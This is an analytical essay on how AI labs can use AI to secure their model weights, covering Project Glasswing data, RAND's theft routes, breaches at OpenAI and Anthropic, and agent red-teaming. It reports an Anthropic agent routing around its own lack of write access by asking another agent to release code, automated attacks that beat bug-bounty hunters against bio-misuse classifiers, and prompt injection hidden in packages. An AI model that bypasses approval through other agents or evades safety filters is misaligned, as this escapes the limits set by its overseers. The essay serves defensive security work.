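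Clinton argues that several specialised reviewers don't share blind spots. This is probably too optimistic if Claude both writes and reviews the code, since a mistake the model doesn't recognise may get past every copy of it. Human reviewers and conventional scanners provide a more independent check. Anthropic's security team also tests new review agents by trying to slip malicious changes past them. The share of these changes that the agents catch would be a better measure of the company's defences than either published figure, but Clinton doesn't give it.

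One incident at Anthropic shows why agents must not be able to bypass the approval step. An agent that investigated faults could read logs but couldn't change code. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude agent that could write code and asked it to release a fix. A human reviewer caught the request. Clinton concluded that a lab must limit what each agent can do, including through other agents, instead of relying on the instructions it gives them.

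### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the closest test so far of the labs' main claim, that defenders with a better model can fix flaws before attackers find them. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of large organisations for defensive work on their own software and on open-source projects. The launch partners were Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations gained access in June.

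The partners soon reported large gains. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, flagged 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, according to Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*. But companies with a new tool may search harder, and other AI tools were improving at the same time, so these reports cannot show how much of the gain came from the model.

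To separate the model's effect from these other changes, Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, compared the 13 firms with 267 Chinese ones, which Anthropic's terms barred from using any of its models. The data came from the CVE list, an international public register of software flaws, and the Chinese national database. Mosk measured how much each group's monthly disclosures grew between the six months before the launch and the six months after it, and attributed the Glasswing firms' extra growth to the model. This assumes that without Mythos the two groups would have grown at the same proportional rate. The evidence for that is reasonably good. The groups did not diverge significantly in the months before the partners got access, and a test with a pretend launch date one year earlier showed no effect. Adding nine Russian firms, which had only ten flaws between them, did not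 change the result.

Disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to those by the Chinese firms. Each Glasswing firm had been disclosing an average of 29 flaws a month, and the model added about 36. High-impact flaws rose most, by about 150%. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, also roughly doubled, so the gains extended beyond memory-safety flaws that a crash can confirm. The number of flaws that firms credited to their own staff rose from about 4 to 32 per firm each month, which is the best evidence that the model was finding new flaws.

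Repairs did not slow down, at least for the flaws Mosk could observe. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' reports to software makers, records when it reports each flaw and when a fix comes out. Compared with other companies, Glasswing firms fixed these flaws as quickly as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Security teams at Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, had no access to Mythos. Their median time to ship a fix for a Glasswing firm's flaw stayed at one day.

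The evidence on attacks is less clear and depends on the comparison group. Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese companies, but only up to May 2026, because some of those companies may have gained access in June.

| Outcome for Glasswing firms | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
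| Share exploited within one month | Down about two thirds | No significant change |
| Share exploited within three months | No significant change | Down about two thirds |
| Share already exploited when disclosed | Down about 70% | Down about 60% |
| Number exploited | Too few cases for a full estimate | No significant change |

The shorter period explains part of the gap between 120% and 40%, since the effect grew over time. More importantly, the share of flaws that attackers exploited fell, but the number of exploited flaws didn't. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 377 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.7%, within three months. If the firms disclose twice as many flaws and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share halves, but the firms' customers are no safer. Mosk calls this dilution and describes the fall in the share as "suggestive rather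 than established".

The study shows that a better model finds many more real and serious flaws, and it gives no sign that publishing them helped attackers. It doesn't yet show that defenders are leaving attackers with fewer flaws to use, which is what a lab worried about theft needs. That effect could appear later. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The firms also have only about four zero-days a month between them, so even a large fall would be hard to detect in half a year. The data rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction.

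Several other limits affect how much the results say about security:

- **Disclosure is not discovery.** Nobody knows how many flaws the firms found and kept private, or how many remain. The study therefore cannot estimate c, the share fixed.
- **The comparison firms are different.** The 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name disclosed about five flaws a month each, against 29 for a Glasswing firm, and they follow stricter Chinese disclosure rules. They also had other AI tools, so the study measures the advantage of Mythos over weaker models, not over having no AI.
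- **Slow repairs may be missing.** The data on repair speed cover only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month. Some of the rest may be waiting for repair.
- **Installation is invisible.** The records show when a software maker released a patch, but not when customers installed it.

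The CVE list mostly covers software that other people install, because they need to know about the fix, so a flaw in a lab's private training system or inference servers would normally never appear there. When Mosk leaves Anthropic out, the estimated rise increases from about 120% to about 137%, so Anthropic's disclosures grew less than those of the other firms. That could be because Anthropic ships little software to customers, and we can learn almost nothing from it about the code that protects Anthropic's weights.

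### The repair backlog

Repairs have fallen furthest behind in open-source software, much of which is maintained by volunteers. Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws in these projects looks much worse than Mosk's data on large firms. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the following figures for the ledger as of 2 November 2026, from VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability information.

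| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in all, so about four fifths weren't in the ledger. Between early September and early November the total grew by nearly 12,000, while the number marked fixed rose by 15.

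These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in bulk, and its records are inconsistent. In September its dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while the ledger showed 202. By the end of November the company had confirmed 629 patches, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That raises the share of reported flaws that have been patched from about 4% to about 12%, which is still low. The ledger also leaves out the part of Glasswing where repair should be fastest. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

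Human review is a bottleneck both at Anthropic and among maintainers. Anthropic said in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", having manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It responded by letting maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves, and it sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to those who asked for everything. This relieves Anthropic's reviewers but adds work for maintainers, who may have other jobs. Much of that work can be wasted, as with curl's 19 rejected reports.

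Maintainers will soon have less time to fix flaws before they are made public. For serious flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic will usually wait 30 days before publication instead of 90. The limit is 45 days for other flaws and remains seven for any that attackers are already exploiting. The company argues that 90 days made sense when a flaw could stay secret for months, but that it no longer can. It will include a patch or workaround with its reports where possible, negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, and exempt findings that no human has reviewed. If rediscovery is as common as Anthropic believes, waiting longer would mostly protect attackers who already know about the flaw. But if maintainers continue to repair flaws at the rate the ledger shows, the new policy will also give every other attacker a list of serious flaws they can still exploit.

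### Why a lab may do better, and where it depends on others

A lab repairing its own code has several advantages over a volunteer maintainer. It can pay engineers to confirm findings, run its best models, and give those models the design documents and records of past decisions that explain how the code should behave. It also controls the machines that run the code, so it can install a fix everywhere once the fix passes the tests, instead of waiting for thousands of users to install it as a volunteer must.

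Brockman gives a small example of what one owner with full control can do. An OpenAI product took about 15 minutes to find 13 weaknesses in Brockman's personal website and about an hour to fix them, which included changing the site's settings, removing an outdated piece of code and moving the site to another hosting service. A lab would be unlikely to change the servers that hold its weights so casually, because an error could interrupt service for millions of customers, but it too can give one team the authority to find a flaw and repair it.

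Mosk's findings for large firms fit this account, as do Mozilla's 271 repairs in one browser release. There are very few published figures for the labs' own internal systems. The largest comes from EconoTimes, which reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues internally. The article doesn't give the issues' severity, how many of them AI found, how long the fixes took, or how many issues remain. Without knowing how many remain, we can't tell whether Anthropic has repaired nearly everything or only a small part. Anthropic's *Claude Code Security* calls Claude's reviews of the company's code "extremely effective", but it is a product announcement.

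A lab also runs a lot of code that it didn't write. Anthropic has used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which it says support much of its own infrastructure. Part of the backlog in the public ledger is therefore in software that the labs themselves depend on. If a volunteer hasn't repaired a flaw in a program that a lab uses, an attacker who finds the flaw may be able to use it against the lab.

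The lab doesn't have to wait for the volunteer, however, because open-source licences let it patch its own copy as soon as it has confirmed a flaw, before the public hears of it. It must then maintain a private version and reapply its changes to each new release, which would be a lot of work across 1,000 projects, even with AI. Paying for maintainers' time and sending them working patches would probably be cheaper in the long run. OpenAI and Anthropic both have programmes to help open-source projects, and expanding them would be in the labs' own interest.

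### Removing whole classes of flaw

A lab that finds and repairs flaws one at a time still has Anderson's problem, because it can never be sure it has found them all. Two older ideas could avoid this by making certain flaws impossible, and AI may make both practical.

The first is to rewrite software in a memory-safe language. In older languages such as C, the programmer decides when to reserve and release memory, and a mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite data. Memory-safe languages prevent nearly all these mistakes, either by refusing to build a program that contains one, as Rust does, or by managing memory automatically, as Python does. Companies have known this for years but seldom rewrote large programs, because rewriting them took too much skilled labour. Clinton says Claude now automates large changes of this general kind at Anthropic, covering tens of thousands of lines in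 days. Previously, a security chief would have had to ask every department for engineers over several quarters.

Memory-safety flaws make up 36.3% of the flaws disclosed in the Glasswing firms' products since January 2024. In the earlier example, the lab has fixed 99% of its flaws, and an attacker who finds 50 flaws has about a 39% chance that at least one still works. If rewriting removed 36.3% of the attacker's discoveries and left everything else the same, that chance would fall to about 27%. The benefit could be larger, because AI finds memory-safety flaws most easily, so they probably make up more than 36.3% of what an AI-assisted attacker would find.

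Rewriting code in Rust is worthwhile, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved. More than half the flaws that these firms disclosed before Glasswing were of a kind that no automatic test can confirm. A program in Rust can still have such flaws, such as showing one user's data to another, and a rewrite may introduce new ones. Much AI research code is already in Python, so a lab probably has most to gain from rewriting the operating systems, drivers and libraries underneath it, many of which the lab doesn't own.

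The second idea is formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program has a certain property. An engineer first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must always or never do. Clinton's example of the sort of rule Anthropic now tests for is that one user must never be able to read another user's data. Somebody then writes a proof that the code obeys the rule, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. The proof covers every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. In the earlier formula, c would be 100% for violations of that rule, so the number of guesses the attacker made would no longer matter.

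The obstacle has always been labour, because proofs about real software are long and tedious. Brockman hopes models will take over this work. AI suits it better than bug-hunting because a lab doesn't have to trust the model's work. The checker rejects a mistaken proof, whereas a person has to spend time on a mistaken bug report. A lab would probably start with something small and critical, such as the program that decides who may read the weights. If proofs took less labour, the small, bug-free core that Anderson considered in 2001 could also be larger.

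But a proof guarantees only what the specification states. If the engineers forget a rule, the checker will accept a program that breaks it. Suppose a lab proves that its storage system releases weights only to authorised accounts. An attacker with an authorised engineer's password can still copy them without violating the specification. The proof also assumes that the processor, the operating system and the tool that translates source code into machine code all work correctly, unless the lab has verified those too. It may not cover information that leaks indirectly, for example through how long the program takes to answer. And whenever an engineer changes the code, the lab has to check the proof again and perhaps repair it, which adds significant work for a company that ships eight times as much code as it used to.

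Writing the specification may therefore become the hard part. A model can draft one, but proof checking doesn't show whether the specification matches what the lab intended, so a person who understands the system still has to read it. Brockman doesn't identify any part of OpenAI's systems that the company has already verified.

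## Ways into a lab that code review cannot close

A stolen password is one of many ways into a lab that don't depend on a flaw in its own code. RAND's report on model weights lists 38 routes, in nine categories, a thief might take. Attackers have used the vast majority of them in real operations, though mostly not against AI labs.

The table below roughly sorts these weaknesses by whether an AI model could find them by reading source code. RAND did not address that question, but its descriptions are detailed enough to support a rough answer. "Found" means the weakness is a mistake in code, so a good enough reviewer with the source could see it. "Partly found" means either that only some cases are visible in code, or that the flaw is already known and the difficulty is fixing it.

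| RAND's category | Routes | Found | Partly found | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Physical access | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
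| Supply chain | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 38 | 4 | 11 | 23 |

The four routes that code review covers best are zero-days that an attacker finds one at a time, zero-days that a state collects in bulk, flaws in the software that controls access, and flaws in machine-learning software. Some of the other entries are debatable, and the counts don't measure risk. The physical routes include a military takeover of a data centre, which is much less likely than an attack on an unpatched server.

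An attacker can choose which route to try. Anthropic writes in its roadmap that "security is fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting in through a software flaw and a 20% chance through a contractor. If the lab's AI cuts the software chance to 3%, an attacker who can try only one route switches to the contractor, and the chance of a break-in falls from 30% to 20%. For an attacker who can try both independently, it falls from 44% to about 22%. In either case, removing the remaining software flaws would still leave a 20% chance of a break-in until the lab reduced the risk from the contractor.

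### Credentials and permissions

Computers recognise people and programs by credentials such as passwords, digital keys and access tokens. An attacker who has one can use a system as its designers intended, so the code may have no flaw to find. According to figures that RAND cites, 57% of employees write passwords on sticky notes and 62% share them by text message or email.

Developers also leave credentials in their code. About 5.5 in every 1,000 changes saved on GitHub, a site that hosts code, contain an unprotected password or key. A code reviewer can catch these, but so can a free scanner that GitHub provides. AI is more useful for searching chat messages, documents and logs, where a secret may not follow a standard pattern. AI can't find a password written on a sticky note, so a lab needs logins that require a physical security key as well as a password, and credentials that expire quickly.

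The damage a stolen credential can do depends on its permissions. The thieves who took the financial data of 110 million Target customers started with a heating and ventilation contractor that had access to the retailer's network. AI could help a great deal by comparing what each account is allowed to do with what it actually does, and by looking for indirect paths to access. For example, an engineer who can't read the weights may be able to edit a script that runs under an account that can. A person could trace one such path, but probably not all the paths among thousands of accounts.

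Somebody then has to remove the excess permissions, even from people who want to keep them. RAND was particularly concerned about "break glass" accounts, which let a few people bypass the normal defences in an emergency or for legal reasons. An AI audit can list these accounts, and the obvious protection is to require a second person's approval for each use. Anthropic included two-party authorisation among the measures for its ASL-3 standard, which covers models that could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons.

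A more drastic option is to stop staff from handling weights at all. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of earlier safety targets, describes a possible pilot in which even researchers would reach models only through a software interface. That would leave far fewer passwords worth stealing. The company listed the idea in February 2026 but chose to start with two other projects.

### Settings and forgotten copies

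Secure software can still expose data if somebody configures it badly. RAND cites a collection of more than 20,000 reported US data breaches, over 11% of which involved an organisation disclosing information by accident. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including keys and more than 30,000 internal messages, through one access token that granted more than its creator intended. Model weights also run to terabytes, so their size would not have protected them from such a mistake. Limits on outgoing traffic help only if the exposed copy is on a network they cover.

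Many companies keep their settings in text files next to their code, and a model can review those files like code. Other settings exist only in a supplier's web console. To check these, a lab can give its model access to the console or have the model try to fetch files from outside without logging in. The usual safeguard is to make everything private by default, so that forgetting a setting doesn't expose anything.

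RAND also warns about extra copies of the weights, such as backups, versions saved during training, or a temporary copy that a researcher never deleted. The security team may not know they exist. Code review can find the program that makes a copy but can't show whether the copy still exists. Searching the lab's storage for very large files would find most of them. The search doesn't require AI, but a model could help work out what each file is and who needs it.

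### People and suppliers

RAND explains that an intelligence agency's recruiters can hide who they are when they seek an engineer's help, and choose a story to suit the target. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hear from a supposed campaigner for a slowdown. Another might receive money to try a new product that is really malware. Recruiters can also ask for a small, improper favour and then threaten to expose it, or train an agent for years before the agent applies for a job.

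A model can check work email for signs of impersonation, but it can't check an approach made at a conference or on a private phone. Vetting, two-person approval and an easy way to report suspicious contacts matter more. Labs are now hiring people who know espionage methods. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA.

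In February 2026, Anthropic considered a pilot of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles, but did not select it either. In May 2025, it had changed its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Before that, the standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. ASL-3 is therefore weaker on this point than RAND's similarly named SL3, which should stop insiders.

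Contractors and suppliers create the same risks on networks that the lab doesn't control. In 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ got into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through one of Okta's suppliers, and from there gained access to 366 companies. A lab usually can't inspect its suppliers' code or settings, let alone those of their suppliers. But the lab's AI can check which systems each supplier can reach and watch how the supplier uses them. Sending suppliers less data is more reliable, because attackers can't steal data from a supplier that never received it.

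Suppliers may also hold tokens that let them use AI models. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers have been stealing such tokens and using AI to speed up their attacks. A thief can use a stolen token to run a model on somebody else's account. This is much less serious than losing the weights, because the developer can cancel the token.

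### Software updates

The open-source packages that a lab builds into its software can also carry malware, even if the lab's own code is flawless. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can publish a malicious version, which other people's computers then install automatically.

AI makes it more practical to examine every new version of every package before installing it, which few companies could do by hand. But a model may miss disguised malware, and a package can contain prompt injection aimed at the model reviewing it. Two simpler controls don't require the lab to recognise the malware. A lab can specify the exact version it wants, instead of accepting whichever one the maintainer currently labels as the right one. It can also refuse any package published in the last few days, in the hope that somebody else discovers the problem first.

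Waiting to install a new version is risky when it contains an urgent security fix, so a lab needs a way to make exceptions. A model seems well suited to checking that an urgent update contains the fix and nothing suspicious, with a person making the final decision.

### Hardware, buildings and eavesdropping

Chips and other devices contain firmware, which is software built into the hardware. Manufacturers usually keep its source code secret. A model can try to analyse the machine code instead, but this is harder because machine code lacks the descriptive names and comments that programmers write in source code. A flaw in the circuits themselves may not appear in any code.

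These weaknesses matter to a lab because the weights have to be in a chip's memory while the model runs. In January 2024 researchers revealed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data, possibly including weights, that another program on the same machine had left in a graphics chip's memory. RAND added that people were still reporting serious flaws in graphics-chip drivers at a high rate. A lab can ask manufacturers to let independent auditors see their source code, and can check that firmware carries the maker's digital signature before it runs. The signature shows that nobody has altered the firmware since the maker signed it, but not that the firmware was safe when signed.

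Some physical attacks are cheap. RAND found a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. In London, attackers posing as overnight cleaners put devices that record keystrokes on computers at the Sumitomo Mitsui bank. Almost 12% of the breaches in the US collection had some physical element. A model can compare door records with work schedules or flag odd behaviour on camera, but most of the protection comes from guards, locks and disabled USB ports.

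On 19 October 2026 Anthropic added physical security at data centres and "platform security" to a list of improvements that it hopes to make by July 2027. It said both matter more as it builds its own data centres and runs more "bare-metal" machines, which have no cloud provider's software between the lab and the hardware. The company will therefore have to do work that a cloud provider used to do. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of the list, but by its own weakest-link argument, its security will depend on which items it leaves unfinished.

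Attackers can also exploit the sound, heat and radio signals that computers give off, which reveal something about what the computers are doing. This is called a side-channel attack. Many experts think such leaks are too slow for stealing weights directly. At a kilobyte per second, a terabyte would take about 32 years. But a typical encryption key is only 32 bytes, so an attacker could copy one almost at once and use it to decrypt weights stolen some other way. RAND cites researchers who used $3,000 of equipment to extract keys from outside a room.

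A hidden microphone could pick up research ideas as well as passwords, and a recording device has already been found at OpenAI. AI might help interpret unusual radio signals, but somebody still has to search the building, shield sensitive rooms and keep phones out of them. According to NBC Miami's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, Anthropic said in an earlier version of its safety policy that it would begin sweeping its offices for hidden devices.

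### What has gone wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic

Seven known incidents give a rough test of how much code review misses. They range from embarrassing leaks to an intrusion into a lab's internal systems.

| Incident | How it began | Would review of the lab's own code have caught it? | What else might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal messaging, 2023 | Not publicly known | Unknown | Unknown |
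| OpenAI user data at Mixpanel, November 2025 | Phishing by text message at a supplier | No | Giving the supplier less data |
| Anthropic's unpublished files, March 2026 | An outside publishing tool made files public by default | No | Private defaults, or a scan from outside |
| Claude Code source, March 2026 | A debugging file in a public release | Probably not | An automatic check of each finished package |
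| Axios package at OpenAI, March 2026 | A hijacked maintainer's account | Partly, because OpenAI's build settings were unsafe | Exact versions and a waiting period |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A contractor's access and a guessed location | No | Narrower permissions for contractors |
| TanStack packages at OpenAI, May 2026 | Attackers abused another project's publishing process | No | A waiting period on every device |

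Code review had a good chance of helping in only one of the seven incidents in the table, but the sample is biased. When review catches a flaw in time, there is no incident to report. State agencies also try not to be noticed, so their operations are probably missing. The table is good evidence that labs have important weaknesses outside their code, but it can't show what share of attacks use them.

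Bearman mentions reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. This case is the least informative because we don't know how the hacker got in, so we can't tell which defence failed.

Anthropic's two leaks in March were ordinary mistakes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, reports that anyone who knew what to ask for could retrieve close to 3,000 unpublished files, including some about an unannounced model. Anthropic blamed "human error" in the settings and said its AI tools were not involved. Nolan points out that AI coding tools make exposed files like these easier to find. The lab can run the same search first, even without a better model than the attacker's.

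Later that month Anthropic released a version of Claude Code, its coding agent, with a source map, a file that lets developers trace a finished program back to its original code. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the file exposed more than 512,000 lines of code. A reviewer could have read all of them without finding the mistake, which was in the packaging.

The Mythos Preview incident combined weaknesses at two outside companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's account that members of a private online chat reached the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration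 supported the story.

The group was reportedly still using the model when the story appeared two weeks later, though not for hacking. The Next Web reports that Anthropic found no evidence of effects beyond the contractor's systems. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off access. One security executive speculated to Fortune that if a random online group could get in, China must already have done so. That is unproven, but the incident shows that a determined outsider could reach Anthropic's most restricted product without finding a flaw in its code.

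OpenAI's two package incidents show how hard it can be to apply a known remedy everywhere. One involved Axios, a widely used code library (not the news site). The Hacker News (2026), in another article, reports that Google traced the library's compromise to a North Korean group. OpenAI ran the poisoned version in the process that certifies its Mac apps as genuine. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration. The process accepted a label that could point to new code instead of requiring an exact version, and it had no waiting period for new packages. A model reviewing the configuration file could have flagged both problems. With OpenAI's signing certificate, the attackers could have passed off malware as an OpenAI app. OpenAI concluded that they probably did not get the certificate, but replaced it anyway.

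Six weeks after the Axios compromise, malware in TanStack, another set of code packages, reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI was still rolling out the waiting period, and those devices didn't have it yet. *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a hacking group had distributed 84 malicious packages. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (OpenAI, 2026) says the malware stole a limited number of credentials from code repositories the two employees could open. Those repositories also held certificates for OpenAI's apps, so the company had to replace them again. It found no sign that the attackers had used the stolen credentials or taken other material. OpenAI already knew what to do, so a better model for finding flaws would not have helped much, but a tool that listed every unprotected device might have.

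OpenAI used Mixpanel to analyse visits to its website for developers. Attackers exported limited information about some users from Mixpanel without entering OpenAI's systems. CPO Magazine reports that OpenAI then dropped Mixpanel and extended its security checks on other suppliers.

CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with help from Claude, a rival lab's model. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) identifies the target as a code repository. A repository can be valuable to attackers for its credentials as well as its code, as the TanStack case showed.

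### Anthropic's isolated environment

A lab could block many remote routes by disconnecting its most sensitive machines from the internet, a measure called an air gap. A remote attacker could not then use a stolen password to log in to those machines. But the air gap would make researchers' work harder, and until recently Anthropic doubted that the idea was practical.

In April 2026 Anthropic began designing a small-scale version of its main research systems under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few tightly limited remote connections and matching physical protection. It planned to finish a list of components and a first estimate of costs and timelines by 15 May, but on 5 May it moved the deadline to 30 September so that staff could work on more immediate improvements. It also said that early discussions had left it "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible within one to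 two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

By October Anthropic was more positive. It had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to test how much productivity it would lose. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun introducing them in its working systems. It planned to put some inference systems in isolated environments soon, though inference systems that serve customers can be only partly isolated.

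Anthropic considers the project broadly successful, but it did not concentrate on the physical controls in the original plan. An air gap depends on physical controls because people still carry data and updates across it. RAND cites a study that found 17 malware families, all with suspected links to states, that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years. One expert told RAND that classified networks meant to be isolated accidentally communicated with the internet about 300 times a year. An air gap also does little to stop an authorised employee from walking out with a copy.

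Anthropic's October update gives no figure for the loss of productivity, which was the main thing the prototypes were testing. Isolating machines that only run finished models is easier than isolating researchers who constantly change code, install packages and share results. The update is therefore encouraging about inference systems but gives much less reason to expect that Anthropic can soon isolate its research.

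## Using AI to attack the lab's own systems first

Many of the weaknesses that code review misses lie in the connections between systems, such as a forgotten account or a server that too many people can use. An intruder finds them by getting in and looking around. A lab can find them first by red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems. Companies have traditionally hired human testers to do this for a few weeks a year. AI agents can do it every day and check far more accounts and machines, though they can't test whether an engineer would take a bribe.

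### Finding the paths to the weights

An attack path is a chain of steps from a possible starting point, such as a contractor's account, to something worth stealing. To find these paths, agents first list the lab's machines, accounts and permissions. They record who can log in to each machine, which passwords it stores and which other machines it can contact.

The agents then work out what each permission would give an attacker, including indirect access gained by editing another account's script. Once they have found enough of these links, an ordinary program can map them and trace every route to the weights. AI is most useful for finding links that no official list contains, such as a password somebody pasted into a chat message.

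The table below shows an invented example with four paths. The build server turns code into finished programs. The backup account copies everything in storage each night, so it can read the weights.

| Attacker starts at | Then controls | Then controls | And reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's account | Build server | Backup account | Weights |
| Researcher's laptop | Build server | Backup account | Weights |
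| Website server | Build server | Backup account | Weights |
| Researcher's laptop | Test cluster | Inference server | Weights |

Suppose the first three paths exist because an engineer once saved the backup account's password on the build server. Deleting that password cuts all three. The lab could also bar the contractor, the researcher and the website from the build server, but that would take three changes and stop people from doing their jobs. The fourth path needs a separate fix. The inference server can't work without the weights, so the lab would have to cut the server's link to the test cluster instead.

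A single change can also create many attack paths. If 200 accounts can use the build server, the engineer who saved the password there created 200. Somebody reviewing that change alone might see nothing wrong. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident warns that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks.

A path on the map may not work, perhaps because a firewall blocks one of the connections, so the agents have to try it. Testing paths on a live network could interrupt a service or expose real data. A lab can reduce the risk by putting a dummy file next to the weights and counting a test as successful if an agent reads it. It can also stop agents from deleting anything and require a person's approval for any step that might cause an outage. Controls separate from the agents should enforce these limits, because an agent may ignore its instructions.

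### Why the tests have to be continuous

A test's results apply only to the network as it was that day. Suppose a lab accidentally creates one new path to its weights each month, and every test finds all the open paths. With one test a year, each path stays open for an average of six months, so an attacker who arrives on a random day will find about six. With daily tests, each path stays open for an average of half a day before the lab discovers it.

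After finding an attack path, the lab still has to close it. If that takes a week, daily testing leaves each path open for seven and a half days on average. Testing every hour would barely help because repair is the bottleneck, as it is in code review.

Brockman says OpenAI uses this kind of testing to check its "security invariants", properties it believes always hold. One might be that no test machine can reach the internet. Rechecking this after every change is a good use for AI because the work is repetitive and the answer is usually clear.

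Brockman describes the testing as already under way across OpenAI's products, infrastructure and systems. But the company's technical report, published the same month, says of its research environments that existing security and red-team processes were carrying out the first assessments, and that the company was still working towards autonomous, continuous red-teaming. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had made more progress in some parts of the company than in others.

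### How capable the attacking agents are

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network to measure whether a model can carry out a long attack by itself. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. Mosk reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model.

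With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. More importantly, the network had no active defenders. If defenders had a 5% chance of catching the model at each step, it would get through 32 steps undetected only 19% of the time. With a 30% chance of completing the attack when undetected, its overall chance of success would be about 6%.

The lack of defenders matters much less when a lab is testing itself. Its security team can let the agents continue after detecting them, to find out what else they can reach. The lab can also try as often as it likes, so a model can be useful for testing before it can attack reliably. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, ten attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one complete path. Even an attempt that stops at step 22 reveals about 21 steps that worked, each of which the lab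 could block.

Anthropic has compared automated testing directly with human testers on a different problem, getting past its classifiers, which are filters meant to stop people from using Claude to make biological weapons. Between April and September 2026, the company ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding ways past the filters. It then gave its automated system the same eight questions that bounty participants had tried to get Claude to answer, and tested each against three generations of filter, for a total of 24 combinations. Anthropic reports that the system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

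This test covered misuse filters, not network security, so it does not show that Anthropic's AI can outperform human hackers on a network. Filters are unusually well suited to automated attack because the attacking system can make a huge number of attempts without breaking anything and can quickly tell whether each one worked. An attack on a network involves many different machines, takes much longer per attempt, and may fail without any sign of why.

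The 24 results are also less independent than they look, because they all come from the same eight questions and three related filters. Bounty hunters may stop once they have earned their reward, so their best submission isn't necessarily the best a person could do. Still, winning all 24 is impressive and suggests that automation can replace a lot of human effort wherever a lab can score attempts quickly.

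### The Hugging Face incident

The most informative test of a lab's network happened by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two of its models with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software. The models worked as agents inside isolated test machines, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and work in teams, and had never planned to release.

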